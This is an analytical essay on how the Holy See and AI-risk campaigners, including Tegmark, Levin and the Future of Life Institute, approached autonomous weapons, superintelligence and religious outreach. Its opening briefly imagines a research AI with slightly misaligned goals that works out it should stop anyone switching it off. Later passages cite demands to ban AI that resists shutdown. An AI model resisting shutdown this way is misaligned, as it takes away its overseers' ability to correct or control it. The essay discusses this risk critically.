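The warning in paragraph 101 differs from a warning about losing control of a superintelligent system. In paragraph 101, the disaster begins with a machine built as a weapon and grows as such weapons become more destructive. Loss of control could begin in peacetime, without anyone meaning harm. Suppose a company builds a system for scientific research, and it becomes far better than its operators at planning and persuasion. Its goals differ slightly from the ones its makers intended, and it works out that it will achieve them more reliably if nobody can switch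 it off. The two dangers also need different remedies. A complete ban on autonomous weapons would not affect the research system, while a limit on AI capabilities would not stop an army from sending out a fairly simple drone to kill without human approval.

A campaigner who cited *Antiqua et Nova* as Vatican recognition of existential risk from superintelligence would be overstating it, because the dicasteries mention extinction only in connection with weapons, not in their discussion of diminishing control. A more generous reading of the passage is possible. In its wording, the technology itself acts in ways that threaten humanity, and the researchers who speak of existential risk from AI mostly have more than weapons in mind. Someone could combine this with what the dicasteries concede about control in paragraph 45 and argue that the Vatican already had all the parts of the advocates' case,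 though the dicasteries do not combine them.

### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

The section on war draws on a decade of diplomacy. In May 2014 the states belonging to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons, held their first expert meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi* (2014) carries the statement of Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, the Holy See's representative in Geneva, who told the meeting that well-programmed machines could not truly replace humans in decisions over life and death.

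Tomasi argued that such decisions require compassion and insight, which nobody can program, and that delegating them to a machine leaves nobody sufficiently accountable for a violation of the law. He predicted that a government that risks no casualties of its own would go to war more readily, and that other states would copy the weapons once large states had developed them. He wanted states to act in advance, as they had when they banned blinding laser weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) listed the Holy See as one of only five states that explicitly called for a ban at the meeting, along with Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt and Pakistan.

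By October 2019, thirty states wanted to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to Mauri's *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Many opponents of the weapons object that current technology cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants or judge whether an attack is proportionate. That objection would no longer apply if the technology improved enough, and supporters argue that machines could eventually follow the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do. The Holy See's main objection would still apply because, as Mauri explains, it covers even the lawful killing of a combatant by an autonomous weapon. The Holy See's diplomats reasoned that a soldier who meets the enemy can still be moved to show mercy, while to a machine a human being is only a datum.

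Mauri accepts that this is a moral argument but not yet a legal one, because the law does not require human soldiers to spare a legitimate target either. In 2018 the Holy See therefore invoked the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people in war even where no specific rule does. Diplomats kept the clause vague as a compromise, so it gives the argument a legal basis but does not settle it.

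In a working paper submitted in 2016, the Holy See also said that a weapon is under significant human control only if a supervisor can at least call off a mission, the operator has a good understanding of everything the machine might do, and the environment is fully known and bounded. Weapons that learn for themselves don't meet these conditions, and neither do supervised weapons that act too fast for anyone to intervene. A risk researcher might want much the same conditions for any very powerful AI system, but the Holy See applied them only to weapons.

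This helps to explain why the Vatican asked for a ban on autonomous weapons but not on superintelligence. Its central objection to the weapons is that delegating the decision to kill to a machine is wrong, however well the machine performs. The case against superintelligence, by contrast, depends on a prediction about what such a system would do.

In December 2021 the Holy See expressed disappointment at the minimal progress towards talks on a treaty, according to *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (Zengarini, 2021). In September 2023 its foreign minister, Archbishop Paul Gallagher, told the UN that states should begin negotiating and observe a moratorium until they finished. The Independent reported that Gallagher also liked the idea of an international AI organisation to promote peaceful uses and scientific exchange.

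At the Geneva talks in August 2024, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, who by then held Tomasi's old post, quoted the distinction between a choice and a decision from Francis's G7 speech. *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero* (Balestrero, 2024) asked for a legally binding instrument and an immediate moratorium on developing and using the weapons. Balestrero welcomed references to "appropriate control" and "human judgement" in the draft under discussion, but wanted states to agree on what the terms meant. The Holy See's delegation in New York supported the UN secretary-general's target of a treaty by 2026. The Holy See (2025) repeated both requests in September 2025, five months after Francis died.

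States missed the target. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the chair of the Geneva talks expected them to. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November, after Russia had blocked formal negotiations, the 128 countries involved agreed only to keep talking until 2028.

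## The campaign to put AGI before the pope

While the Holy See's diplomats argued for a ban on autonomous weapons, AI risk advocates began asking the Vatican to consider AGI as a danger in its own right. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, made the request publicly in 2024, and a loose network of researchers and priests took it up after Leo XIV's election.

### Tegmark asks for a pause

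Tegmark began with points on which he and Francis agreed. In *Future of Life Institute Statement on the Pope’s G7 AI Speech*, published four days after Francis's speech in June 2024, Tegmark (2024) backed the pope's call to ban lethal autonomous weapons and said that future AI systems must stay under human control. The institute introduced the statement by saying that Francis had raised the alarm about "out-of-control AI development". This was a generous reading of the speech, which was mostly about the difference between human decisions and machine choices.

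The Pontifical Academy of Sciences had already heard doubts about AGI from inside the industry. At a conference there in May 2024, Keyun Ruan, chief information security officer at Google's parent company, asked, "Why do we need AGI?" (McLellan, 2024, *Tech leaders discuss AI and well-being at Vatican conference*). In September, Francis told the academy he was pleased that it was working on proposals for regulating AI (Holy See, 2024).

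On 24 October 2024 Tegmark spoke at the academy's headquarters in the Vatican Gardens, during a two-day conference on ethical AI. According to Catholic News Service, he argued that the Church must advocate a pause in developing AGI and superintelligence, at least until someone works out how to control such systems or align them with human aims. He gave human cloning as an example of a lucrative technology that the Church had opposed and governments had banned.

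Francis wanted a treaty on AI and a ban on one class of weapon. Tegmark wanted the Church to oppose a whole line of research, including research with peaceful aims, because nobody knew how to control what it might produce. Other speakers had different priorities. Anthony Granado of the US bishops' conference was concerned about job losses. Éric Salobir, the priest whom Silicon Valley executives had approached in 2016, said the industry's ethics tended to be consequentialist and to focus so heavily on long-term gains that they ignored immediate harm. Salobir was criticising companies, but a bishop could easily make the same complaint about campaigners who want the Church to discuss extinction before unemployment.

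Three months later the Vatican published *Antiqua et Nova*, which called AGI hypothetical and did not ask anyone to pause work on it.

### The appeal of September 2025

Tegmark's next opportunity came after Leo XIV was elected pope in May 2025. The Vatican's Fratelli Tutti Foundation, named after Francis's 2020 encyclical on fraternity, then began a project to draft an appeal on AI. A member of the drafting group described the 100-day process in LeggeZero's *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025). The journalist Riccardo Luna coordinated the work, and the papal adviser Paolo Benanti was scientific coordinator. After several online meetings, the group gathered on 11 September in the Fabric of Saint Peter, the office that looks after the basilica. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Tegmark attended in person, while Geoffrey Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari followed online.

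The eighteen drafters named in *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025) included people who were not AI risk advocates, such as the investor Cornelius Boersch, the Nigerian digital rights activist Nnenna Nwakanma and the musician will.i.am. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who studies how AI systems discriminate against vulnerable people, also took part. In Trinity College Dublin's *Dr Abeba Birhane joins world leaders at AI summit at the Vatican* (2025), she said the priority was to confront "ugly realities", such as mass surveillance and the use of AI by technology companies and governments to "power genocide".

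In *What I Learned About Artificial Intelligence at the Vatican*, Boersch recalls expecting to talk mostly about medicine and productivity. Instead, the scientists focused on risks, including a threat to humanity's existence, and their urgency changed how he thought about AI. Yet he left more worried about reckless people and states than about the technology. He did not agree with every recommendation, and he says defence in particular provoked lively debate. According to LeggeZero, the drafters also argued over the word "superintelligence".

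*Fraternity in the age of AI* appeals to the pope, "all Global Leaders" and "all People of Good Will". Its second principle is that AI must be a tool, not an authority. Under this principle, it says that building uncontrollable systems is morally unacceptable and that the law must prohibit it. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "clear and broad public consent". It also asks for a binding treaty and an independent institution with powers to enforce it.

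The drafters use "superintelligence" to mean "agentic technologies with the potential to surpass human intelligence". This is much looser than the usual definition and could also cover AGI. They do not explain who would determine whether scientists agreed or how the public would give its consent. A government would have to settle these points before turning the principle into law, but an appeal for moral leadership can reasonably leave them open.

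The other ten principles range from human dignity to AI's use of energy and water. They include bans on legal personhood for AI and on letting it make life-or-death decisions. Elsewhere, the appeal defends a right to live free of AI and asks policymakers to listen to the workers who prepare its data. The word "extinction" does not appear, and the examples given of "catastrophic effects" are deception, delusion, addiction and loss of autonomy. This breadth probably made the appeal easier for Birhane and Boersch to sign, but it also means that a reader in the Vatican could agree with most of it without thinking about existential risk.

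The AI session was one of fifteen round tables at the World Meeting on Human Fraternity, which ended with a concert and a drone display in St Peter's Square. Tegmark told Religion News Service's *Pope Leo urges ‘covenant of humanity’* (2025) that "we really need moral leadership on this issue". He said he would be delighted by an encyclical stating that AI should be "our tool, not our master". (In October 2026 he praised the Vatican for showing "strong moral leadership", according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*.)

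According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI at the Vatican*, Tegmark and others signed the document to present it to Leo, and Birhane says they presented it. The pope's public response was limited. In his *Address to the Participants in the 3rd World Meeting on Human Fraternity*, Leo XIV (2025) urged participants to say "no" to war and "yes" to peace, and Religion News Service reported that he also spoke about migrants, poverty and loneliness. Trinity College Dublin says he joined the discussion on AI and reaffirmed Francis's support for a single international agreement, which was already Vatican policy. Neither Religion News Service nor Trinity reports that he supported the prohibition on superintelligence.

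### Levin's network and its strategy

By then, a separate group was meeting online to discuss how to interest the Vatican in AGI. *The race to AGI-pill the pope*, Hart's December 2025 report for The Verge, describes how John-Clark Levin had assembled the group of about three dozen academics, scientists, policy researchers and priests, whom he half-jokingly called the "AI Avengers". Levin is research lead at Kurzweil Technologies, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's laboratory, and has long experience in AI safety. He also has Catholic connections. Robert Prevost twice visited his California high school as head of the Augustinian order, long before becoming pope.

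The network grew out of a trip Levin made to Rome soon after the election. At an AI ethics conference hosted by the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, he met others who wanted to involve the Vatican in AGI. He told Hart that his strategy began with the people around the pope. He said his first challenge was to "AGI pill" the Vatican, Silicon Valley slang for convincing someone that AGI is a real and possibly imminent prospect. He wanted clergy to stop treating AGI as a sub-topic of AI. He said that treating it that way was like trying to understand the Industrial Revolution by looking only at the spinning jenny, an early textile machine.

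The work was slow, and Levin guessed that the people who knew both Catholicism and AI safety well could fit in an elevator. Months into the papacy, he still did not know which advisers Leo trusted most on AI. He was also in a hurry because he feared that technology companies would persuade the Vatican to take a laxer view first. Hart thought the claim that these companies were lobbying heavily was credible but hard to verify. The claim gained support in May 2026, when TechCentral.ie (2026) relayed a Politico report that executives from Google, Amazon and Meta had briefly met the pope that spring and then spent several hours discussing AI with Paolo Ruffini, a senior Vatican official. Salobir guided their delegation.

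Levin hoped that once enough insiders were interested, the Vatican would open a formal scientific consultation on AGI, probably under the Pontifical Academy of Sciences or the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences. It would collect evidence from experts around the world to inform the pope, much as Francis had consulted scientists on climate change. The consultation was meant to make up for the Church's lack of technical authority by letting the pope rely on his own academy's findings, rather than judge the forecasts himself or take a lobbyist's word. Levin told Hart that the network was not "trying to suggest theological innovations".

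Papal teaching would come last in Levin's plan, but Vatican observers were already calling it an open secret that Leo was preparing an encyclical on AI. In December, Transformer's sources expected it within weeks. Levin acknowledged that even a pope who agreed with him at once would need a long time to set up and complete a consultation. A consultation could therefore hardly have shaped this encyclical, but it could more realistically have prepared for a later document.

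Levin expects papal teaching to influence both Catholics and the people who build AI. In ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude* (2026), he said that researchers at the leading companies may feel uneasy about their work, but see everyone else carrying on and conclude that the problem is theirs alone. If the pope spoke out, they would find that others shared their unease. The idea is attractive because it does not require the pope to know anything about AI that the researchers don't. However, Levin's only evidence for it is that many non-religious researchers had looked forward to hearing from Leo.

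He also wants the Holy See to mediate between the United States and China. But the Vatican has little influence in Beijing, and Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk told Levin that he could not see how the Church would acquire any. Levin replied that China wants economic access and diplomatic power in the global South, where the pope can speak for countries that have no say in the race to build AGI. In Catholic Futurist's *Can the Pope stop the AI arms race?*, he suggested that this could reduce the intensity of the race by "five or ten percent". The figure is a guess, and he expects only a marginal effect, but he thinks it could still be decisive.

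### Why Leo seemed receptive

Leo studied mathematics at university and is American, so the campaigners thought he would follow technical arguments and deal easily with the mostly American companies developing AGI. He had also made AI a theme of his papacy from the start. Levin was struck that Leo, in his first three days as pope, twice called it the greatest new challenge facing humanity, when he could have picked war, poverty or climate change.

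Levin's reception in Rome encouraged him further. He told Hart that nobody he had spoken to about AGI had dismissed it as impossible. But church officials had been listening politely to technologists at the Minerva Dialogues since 2016 without necessarily adopting their views. Leo's interest in AI also did not clearly show what he thought of AGI, since the concerns he mentioned were human dignity, justice and labour.

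The Builders AI Forum in November 2025 showed both the interest among clergy and its limits. It brought Catholic technologists and investors to the Gregorian University in Rome. Leo sent a message urging them to build systems that help spread the Gospel, according to Catholic News Service's *Pope Leo XIV urges Catholic technologists to spread the Gospel with AI* (2025). The workshops covered practical subjects like healthcare, education and robotics, so Levin organised a dinner and a seminar on AGI alongside them. More people wanted to attend the dinner than the venue could hold, and Levin had not expected so much interest from priests.

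One participant in the seminar had a spare place at a group audience with the pope that week and offered it to Levin. Levin prepared a one-page letter in which, by his summary to Hart, he commended Leo's work on AI, urged a formal scientific consultation on AGI specifically, and offered the AGI community's help. Shortly before the audience, officials merged two groups and moved them to a larger room, so Levin had no chance to speak with Leo personally. He gave the letter to one of the pope's secretaries, as protocol required, and expected at most a form reply.

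The activists' petition about civilisation-ending AGI that Transformer mentioned in December was, by Hart's account, a short private letter rather than a public petition with many signatures. Its central request was for an investigation, not for a papal warning about the end of civilisation.

### Disagreements over what to ask for

During the forum, Levin recorded an episode of the Catholic Futurist podcast with William Jones, who works on the Future of Life Institute's Futures Program, and Father Michael Baggot, a bioethicist at the Pontifical Athenaeum Regina Apostolorum in Rome. All three wanted the Church to speak more forcefully about AI, but they worried about different dangers.

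Levin preferred to discuss engineered viruses. An AI system might soon find a genetic sequence that makes a virus both highly contagious and highly lethal, and he thought this scenario required "no leaps of speculative logic", unlike those in which robots turn evil. He doubted that the United States and China would stop their race to AGI altogether, but he wanted them to renounce its most dangerous practices, just as even defenders of research that makes viruses deadlier would insist on strict laboratory precautions. He was also hopeful about AGI, especially as a way to cure disease.

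Jones was more concerned that people would gradually hand over decisions to AI, including military ones, until they had little control left. He encouraged Christians to ask whether anyone should create superintelligence, and called the ambitions of the companies' leaders "idolatrous". In an article for Compact before the encyclical, he proposed a moral taboo on superintelligence, which would rule out the cautious development that Levin was prepared to accept.

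Baggot began with his fear that Americans who had moral objections to autonomous weapons would build them anyway, because letting a rival get ahead seemed worse. He called this an "existential gamble". He then spoke at length about AI companions, teenage suicides and emotional dependency. He supported the GUARD Act, a bipartisan US bill to restrict minors' access to AI companions, and praised technologists who were building better products. He thought that even if humanity avoided destroying itself, it could end up lulled into a "parallel world" of artificial relationships.

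The campaign's members had different priorities, and the Vatican could satisfy some of them while ignoring the others. Baggot's concerns about children and relationships were already close to Leo's, and a pope could address them fully without mentioning AGI. Jones tried to connect these concerns to AGI by arguing in Compact that chatbots and autonomous weapons already show AI taking over human agency, so the pope need only follow "the logic of his arguments" to reach superintelligence. The connection is looser than he suggests, because a chatbot can harm a teenager without being especially intelligent or escaping anyone's control.

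Campaigners also disagreed about method. Wiaterek, in *Vatican Request for Information on the State of AI*, proposed that the Vatican publish an open request for evidence instead of holding a one-off consultation, whose findings could be out of date before the Church published anything. People who could not travel to Rome or get a meeting could then contribute, including former employees of AI companies, teachers, health workers and communities that AI had affected in ways its developers did not predict. An open request would also have reduced a weakness in Levin's plan. His network was both asking for a consultation and offering to help with it, so sceptics could have accused it of choosing the witnesses.

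### The risk of endorsing a forecast

The main objection to the campaign is that the Church should not stake its authority on a contested forecast. Hart notes that researchers disagree about what AGI is, and that depending on the definition it may already exist, be close or never arrive. If a pope warned that AGI was a few years away and it failed to appear, people would have a reason to discount his other warnings about technology. AI companies also talk constantly about AGI, so a pope who said it was coming could end up promoting their products.

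Jones accepted much of this. He wrote in Compact that superintelligence is a contested concept, and that the Vatican would not want to speak too soon and have later events contradict it. But he argued that religious leaders can say whether people should want such systems without defining them or predicting their arrival. Levin responded by asking for less, a consultation that would commit the pope only to looking into the question. He also warned against waiting for certainty, which will come too late to be useful if the danger is as near as he believes.

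Both answers are reasonable, but Levin's only partly succeeds. Opening a consultation on AGI alone would signal that the Vatican found the prospect credible, and the dispute over genetically modified crops shows how readily the press reports a Vatican meeting as an endorsement. A conditional teaching would be safer. The pope could say that nobody may build a system they cannot control, and leave scientists to determine which systems those are. The September appeal already included almost exactly this principle. The teaching would lose some urgency, because a company could accept the principle and insist that its own systems were under control.

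### The position in May 2026

Before the encyclical appeared, the International Theological Commission, which advises the Holy See's doctrine office, discussed AGI in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, a document about transhumanism and posthumanism. Jones quotes its warning that AGI "could have profound consequences that risk escaping human control". He calls this the first substantial mention of AGI in the Church's official teaching, but the commission's texts are only advisory. The theologians were describing what could happen where people deliberately weaken or abandon parts of their own intelligence, which is closer to Jones's fear of gradually surrendering control than to a system that takes control against its makers' wishes.

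The campaign's most prominent Catholic supporter was Benanti. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, an opinion article for Transformer in December 2025, he argued that superintelligence must not go ahead without sufficient oversight. Despite the title, he was writing in his own name. Sufficient oversight is a weaker condition than those in the appeal he had helped to draft, which were scientific consensus and public consent.

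The Vatican had not announced the consultation on AGI that Levin wanted. Its academies continued to discuss AI in general, and in October 2025 a Vatican seminar, Digital Rerum Novarum, dealt with peace, social justice and human development, as PC Gamer reported. In May 2026 Leo set up a commission on AI drawn from seven Vatican bodies, including the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, according to Fortune (2026). The commission gave the advocates a permanent body to approach, but its remit covered AI as a whole, the framing Levin had spent a year trying to change.

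Leo had not publicly endorsed a pause or a prohibition on superintelligence. He released *Magnifica Humanitas* on 25 May. In *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical*, Levin welcomed it as wise and practical but was surprised that it did not explicitly mention AGI or catastrophic risk. Levin wrote that the Church would soon need another encyclical to address them, "hopefully before AGI arrives".

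## The Future of Life Institute's work with religious groups

The Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, works with many faiths, whereas Levin's network tried to reach one religious leader through the people around him. The institute is a secular non-profit founded in 2014, and its religious programme is the most organised attempt by an AI risk group to enlist believers.

One of the two reasons the Future of Life Institute gives for this work is that companies with unrepresentative beliefs are making decisions for a mostly religious world. On its project page, the institute calls AI's present path "the accidental result of a great race to maximise profits" and says that powerful people in AI either reject the idea of god or talk about god as something humans can create. By this argument, believers deserve a say even if they want faster AI.

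The other reason is leadership. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects* calls for wiser leaders who can "provide moral red lines in order to avert peril", and says that religious leaders can do this in unique ways. The institute has already decided that there is a peril and that somebody must draw lines. One would expect it to spend most of its money asking believers what they think if representation were its main aim, and on informing them and helping them to act if leadership were.

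### Staff and early events

William Jones, who appeared with Levin on the Catholic Futurist podcast, leads the institute's work on religion. In 2024 the institute published articles on AI from Hindu, Catholic, Jewish and Islamic perspectives, and added a Buddhist one in January 2025. It also held small workshops. In July 2024 Christian, Muslim, Jewish and Hindu thinkers met at Jesus College, Cambridge, and Jones led a session at the Museum of the Bible in Washington for computer scientists, academics and Bible translators.

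Later events included more powerful people. In May 2025 Tegmark spoke about religious liberty at the Catholic University of America, alongside the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore and Microsoft's adviser on religious freedom, Suhail Khan. At the same event, Moore launched a letter on AI from evangelical leaders to President Trump. In September Chinmay Pandya of the All World Gayatri Parivar, a Hindu movement, hosted a conference in Haridwar, in northern India, with the institute. The speaker of the lower house of India's parliament attended, as did Stuart Russell and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

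Two months later, Latter-day Saints met at their church's offices in Salt Lake City to discuss AI risks within their own theology. One of the church's Twelve Apostles spoke, and Jones gave the welcoming remarks. Organized Intelligence, a Latter-day Saint initiative that the institute supports, coordinated the meeting.

Events like these reach leaders. The institute cannot itself teach congregations on several continents, so it pays religious groups to do it.

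### The call for proposals

The institute accepted proposals until 2 February 2026. It offered up to $1.5 million in total, in grants of $30,000 to $300,000 for projects lasting up to three years. Seminaries, universities, religious institutions, faith charities and publications in any country could apply. Projects could educate a particular religious group and bring it into the debate, or organise believers at the grassroots. Because AI was developing fast, the institute favoured projects that could show results within a year. It would award only the first year's money at the start, and later payments would depend on progress.

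Every proposal had to include red lines, meaning moral limits that nobody may cross. The institute wrote that it was "obviously up to each group" to choose its own. But it gave two examples, Moore's letter to Trump and the September 2025 appeal to Leo XIV, and both ruled out superhuman AI that nobody can control. The call also said that religious bodies should draw lines "above all, to avoid systems that are uncontrollable", and it referred applicants to the institute's position on AI so that they could "assess alignment". A seminary could still have proposed a red line against chatbots that hear confession, but it would have known that the institute was most concerned about uncontrollable AI.

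The suggested topics were much broader than the examples. Only one of the eight headings covered loss of control and extinction, and the others included work, religious liberty, AI companions and the loss of community. The institute asked, for instance, whether believers should be able to opt out of particular technologies and whether some tasks should always be left to humans.

Recipients could not spend the money on lobbying, supporting political candidates or advocating positions unrelated to AI. In US law, lobbying roughly means trying to influence particular legislation, so a church with a grant could still teach its members that nobody should build superintelligence.

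The institute chose sixteen projects. Eleven are Christian (counting the Latter-day Saints), two are Muslim, one is Hindu and one is Jewish. The sixteenth works with Christian and Muslim leaders in Africa. None is Buddhist. If the institute spent the whole $1.5 million, the average grant would be about $94,000.

The projects have different purposes. New Polity, a Catholic media organisation, will hold an event in Washington to unite Catholics who oppose "inhuman powerful AI". Islamic scholars from the Middle East and North Africa will write a declaration of principles. A network of about 350 churches in more than 120 countries will set red lines and try to influence global governance. Wheaton College, an evangelical college in Illinois, will produce a curriculum for pastors on the spiritual and psychological dangers of social AI. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website, will discuss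 theologically sound uses of AI on a podcast and at a women's conference.

### New Orleans and Washington

In January 2026 the institute held a conference in New Orleans that included religious participants. Richardson describes it in *Keep the Future Human*, written for the G20 Interfaith Forum. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, opened the meeting by describing a "race to replace" people, in which companies no longer treat AI as a tool for human use. He wanted participants to agree on a declaration by the end. In a discussion of human dignity, participants called religious communities essential partners because of their networks of trust and their moral grounding. They also acknowledged that many of these communities felt unprepared for AI, and they wanted to hear the communities' worries about young people, jobs and powerlessness.

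*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) followed in March. Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association endorsed it, along with the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Progressive Democrats of America. The text, reproduced on the campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI*, warns that the race to replace people endangers childhood, family, faith and community. Its opening demands, however, are technical and include off-switches, independent oversight of highly autonomous systems and a ban on AI designed to copy itself or resist shutdown. The declaration also demands a prohibition on superintelligence. That demand did not originate with the participants in the New Orleans conference, since the institute had published a statement in nearly the same words three months earlier.

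The institute's religion team convened a smaller meeting in Washington in June 2026, four months before another dialogue it co-organised. Computer scientists, policy specialists and leaders of several faiths met for two days and spent part of the time discussing Leo XIV's new encyclical in detail. Vish and Khan (2026), in *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together*, report that much of the talk was pastoral. Clergy wanted to know which uses of AI in their ministry might distance them from their congregations. Participants also said that pastors, like their parishioners, get lonely and are tempted to turn to artificial companions.

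Vish belongs to a church and Khan to a Muslim community, and both recognised something from their own tradition in the encyclical's call for "digital sobriety", or restraint in using platforms designed to capture attention. They also criticised the idea for treating AI use as a personal choice when societies need national and global policies. They do not mention superintelligence or extinction in their account, although their host was campaigning to prohibit superintelligence in order to avoid extinction.

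### Curricula for churches and mosques

Vish and Khan work for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a Californian think tank. IST has worked with AI and Faith, a network of experts on technology and religion, to develop courses on AI for evangelical Christians and Muslims. The Future of Life Institute paid for the courses from an earlier grant programme, so they are not among the sixteen projects.

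The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) says that religious leaders are among the most trusted voices in many communities, and that they often want to talk about AI but lack good material. The pilot would therefore produce discussion guides, short videos and reading lists for non-denominational evangelical churches in Southern California and for mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. The partners chose these areas because they have large religious communities and major technology industries. They also planned a "civic engagement hub" to direct members to public consultations on AI. The institute's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* page says the partners hope to expand to other faiths and regions.

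Scholars from both traditions took part. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI Partners* page lists Ali-Reza Bhojani, who teaches Islamic ethics at the University of Birmingham, and Kutter Callaway, a theologian at Fuller Theological Seminary in California. The partners also appointed a steering committee of theologians, philosophers, computer scientists and policy experts. The institute's *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* (2026) introduces the members and says that the courses will cover knowledge and truth, accountability and justice, and the safety of rapidly advancing technologies. The courses will address technical questions of control and alignment, and also a more religious concern, the danger of placing "undue hope in systems we do not fully understand". This warning is a natural way to introduce a congregation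 to AI safety, because people who have heard sermons against idolatry already have a reason to be wary of trusting a powerful thing that nobody understands.

AI and Faith and IST's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* released the finished courses for free in November 2026. Each course has five units. Muslim groups receive a participant handbook, a facilitator guide and slides. Christian groups receive a study guide, a moderator guide and videos that discuss ethical questions through a theological reading of scripture.

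A congregation first gathers a group, perhaps weekly after services or for a single weekend, and finds a facilitator, who need not be a religious leader. The group works through the units, and in the fifth its members decide how to apply what they have learned. The partners expect them to reach different conclusions. Members then take the discussion to their households, local communities and policymakers. The Christian course takes five to ten hours, at the recommended one to two hours a unit. The Muslim course takes at least seven and a half hours, at a recommended minimum of ninety minutes a unit.

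The project says eight local partners tested the material, and it names seven. Three are Christian groups in Pasadena, and a fourth is a church in San Jose. The Muslim partners are the IMAN Center near Seattle, the Lighthouse Mosque in Oakland and Zaytuna College in Berkeley. Some of these hosts were already close to the project. Fuller, where Callaway teaches, is in Pasadena, and Jawad Khaki of the IMAN Center sits on the steering committee. Tests with friendly hosts can show whether a course is clear and the right length, but they are less useful for finding out how a congregation that distrusts technologists or secular campaigners would receive it.

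Feedback from the pilots helped set the recommended session times. AI and Faith and IST describe the pilots without saying how many people attended or whether anyone's opinions changed. A fairly simple test would be to ask participants to list their worries about AI before the first unit and again a month after the last, and to ask the same questions of a similar group that had not yet taken the course. If loss of control moved up the list only among participants, the course would have taught them a new concern. It would have helped them act on concerns they already had if their lists stayed the same but more of them wrote to a legislator.

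### The statement on superintelligence

The institute has also sought the signatures of prominent believers. It launched its statement on superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) noted that the institute had published a letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month halt to AI training, which Silicon Valley ignored. The institute recruited many famous scientists and technologists for that letter, and for the 2025 statement it also recruited evangelical leaders, a Franciscan priest, retired national security officials and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

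The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports it. A short preamble lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom to human extinction. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement, and they do not have to say which concerns they share.

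The best-known religious signatories were Moore, Paolo Benanti and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Benanti signed on his own behalf, but the institute called him "Papal AI Advisor" in its press release, and Transformer's headline was *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the version of that press release now on the institute's website, quotes several signatories' reasons. Yoshua Bengio wanted scientists to work out how to build systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misaligned goals or malicious use. Russell said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense. It only asked companies to make the technology safe enough first, he argued, since the people building it themselves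 see a significant chance that it will wipe out humanity.

Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary". Kim feared that a race without "clear and morally informed parameters" would undermine AI's potential to relieve suffering. Neither mentioned extinction. They also did not mention God, perhaps because they were writing for a general audience.

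The difference would matter most if the technical problem were solved. Russell's objection, as he put it here, would then disappear. Kim would still want to know what moral limits applied. Moore might still consider the machines immoral, but he was referring to ones "that nobody knows how to control", so he too may have been objecting mainly to the danger. The statement's second condition leaves room for all three views, since a public with moral objections could withhold its consent even after the scientists were satisfied.

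But concerns about safety and morality did not divide neatly between the scientists and believers who signed. Bengio also wanted the public to have a stronger say, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who is not religious, used Moore's phrase "completely unnecessary". Kim (2026) gives clearer reasons in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, a Wall Street Journal article which argues that AI needs a "pro-human worldview" to direct it towards human flourishing, and that such a worldview will not emerge by itself. On this view, the churches can contribute something that an AI laboratory could not work out by doing more safety research.

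### Amplifying believers or recruiting them

The institute says it supports religious groups "to voice their faith-specific concerns and hopes". In its call for proposals, it urged them to stand up for their own traditions "rather than caving into pressure", but it also said it wanted projects to "grow and deepen the movement" for the kind of AI future it favours. It evidently sees no conflict between these aims, presumably because it expects believers who understand AI to agree with it.

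Moore and Kim are the best evidence that the institute amplifies views people already hold, because they did not need it to give them a position or a platform. On 23 October 2025, the day after the superintelligence statement, both signed a separate joint statement by Christian and Jewish leaders at a summit in Rome hosted by the American Security Foundation. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* reports that the signatories wanted AI to stay under human control.

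It is harder to tell how much the Future of Life Institute influenced Moore's letter to Trump. The text on the institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* page includes a promise to work with the president "to make America great", which does not sound like the institute's wording. But the letter also contrasts useful AI tools with "smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", and Tegmark had made much the same contrast at the Vatican seven months earlier. Moore may have adopted the idea from him, or they may simply have agreed.

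Believers who wrote for the institute raised concerns that have little to do with superintelligence. The Islamic article argues that individuals and communities should keep the option of refusing AI. The Buddhist one defends freedom of attention and warns against a future of almost effortless satisfaction. The Catholic one argues that AI should respect freedom of speech and religion while recognising that objective moral truths exist. The later grants show a similar range, with Orthodox scholars studying children and the family and Reform Jews examining social justice. None of the sixteen summaries mentions extinction, though one describes planned sessions for Presbyterians and other Christians on topics "from child safety to existential questions". These projects suggest that the institute wanted to do more than recruit people to its gravest concern.

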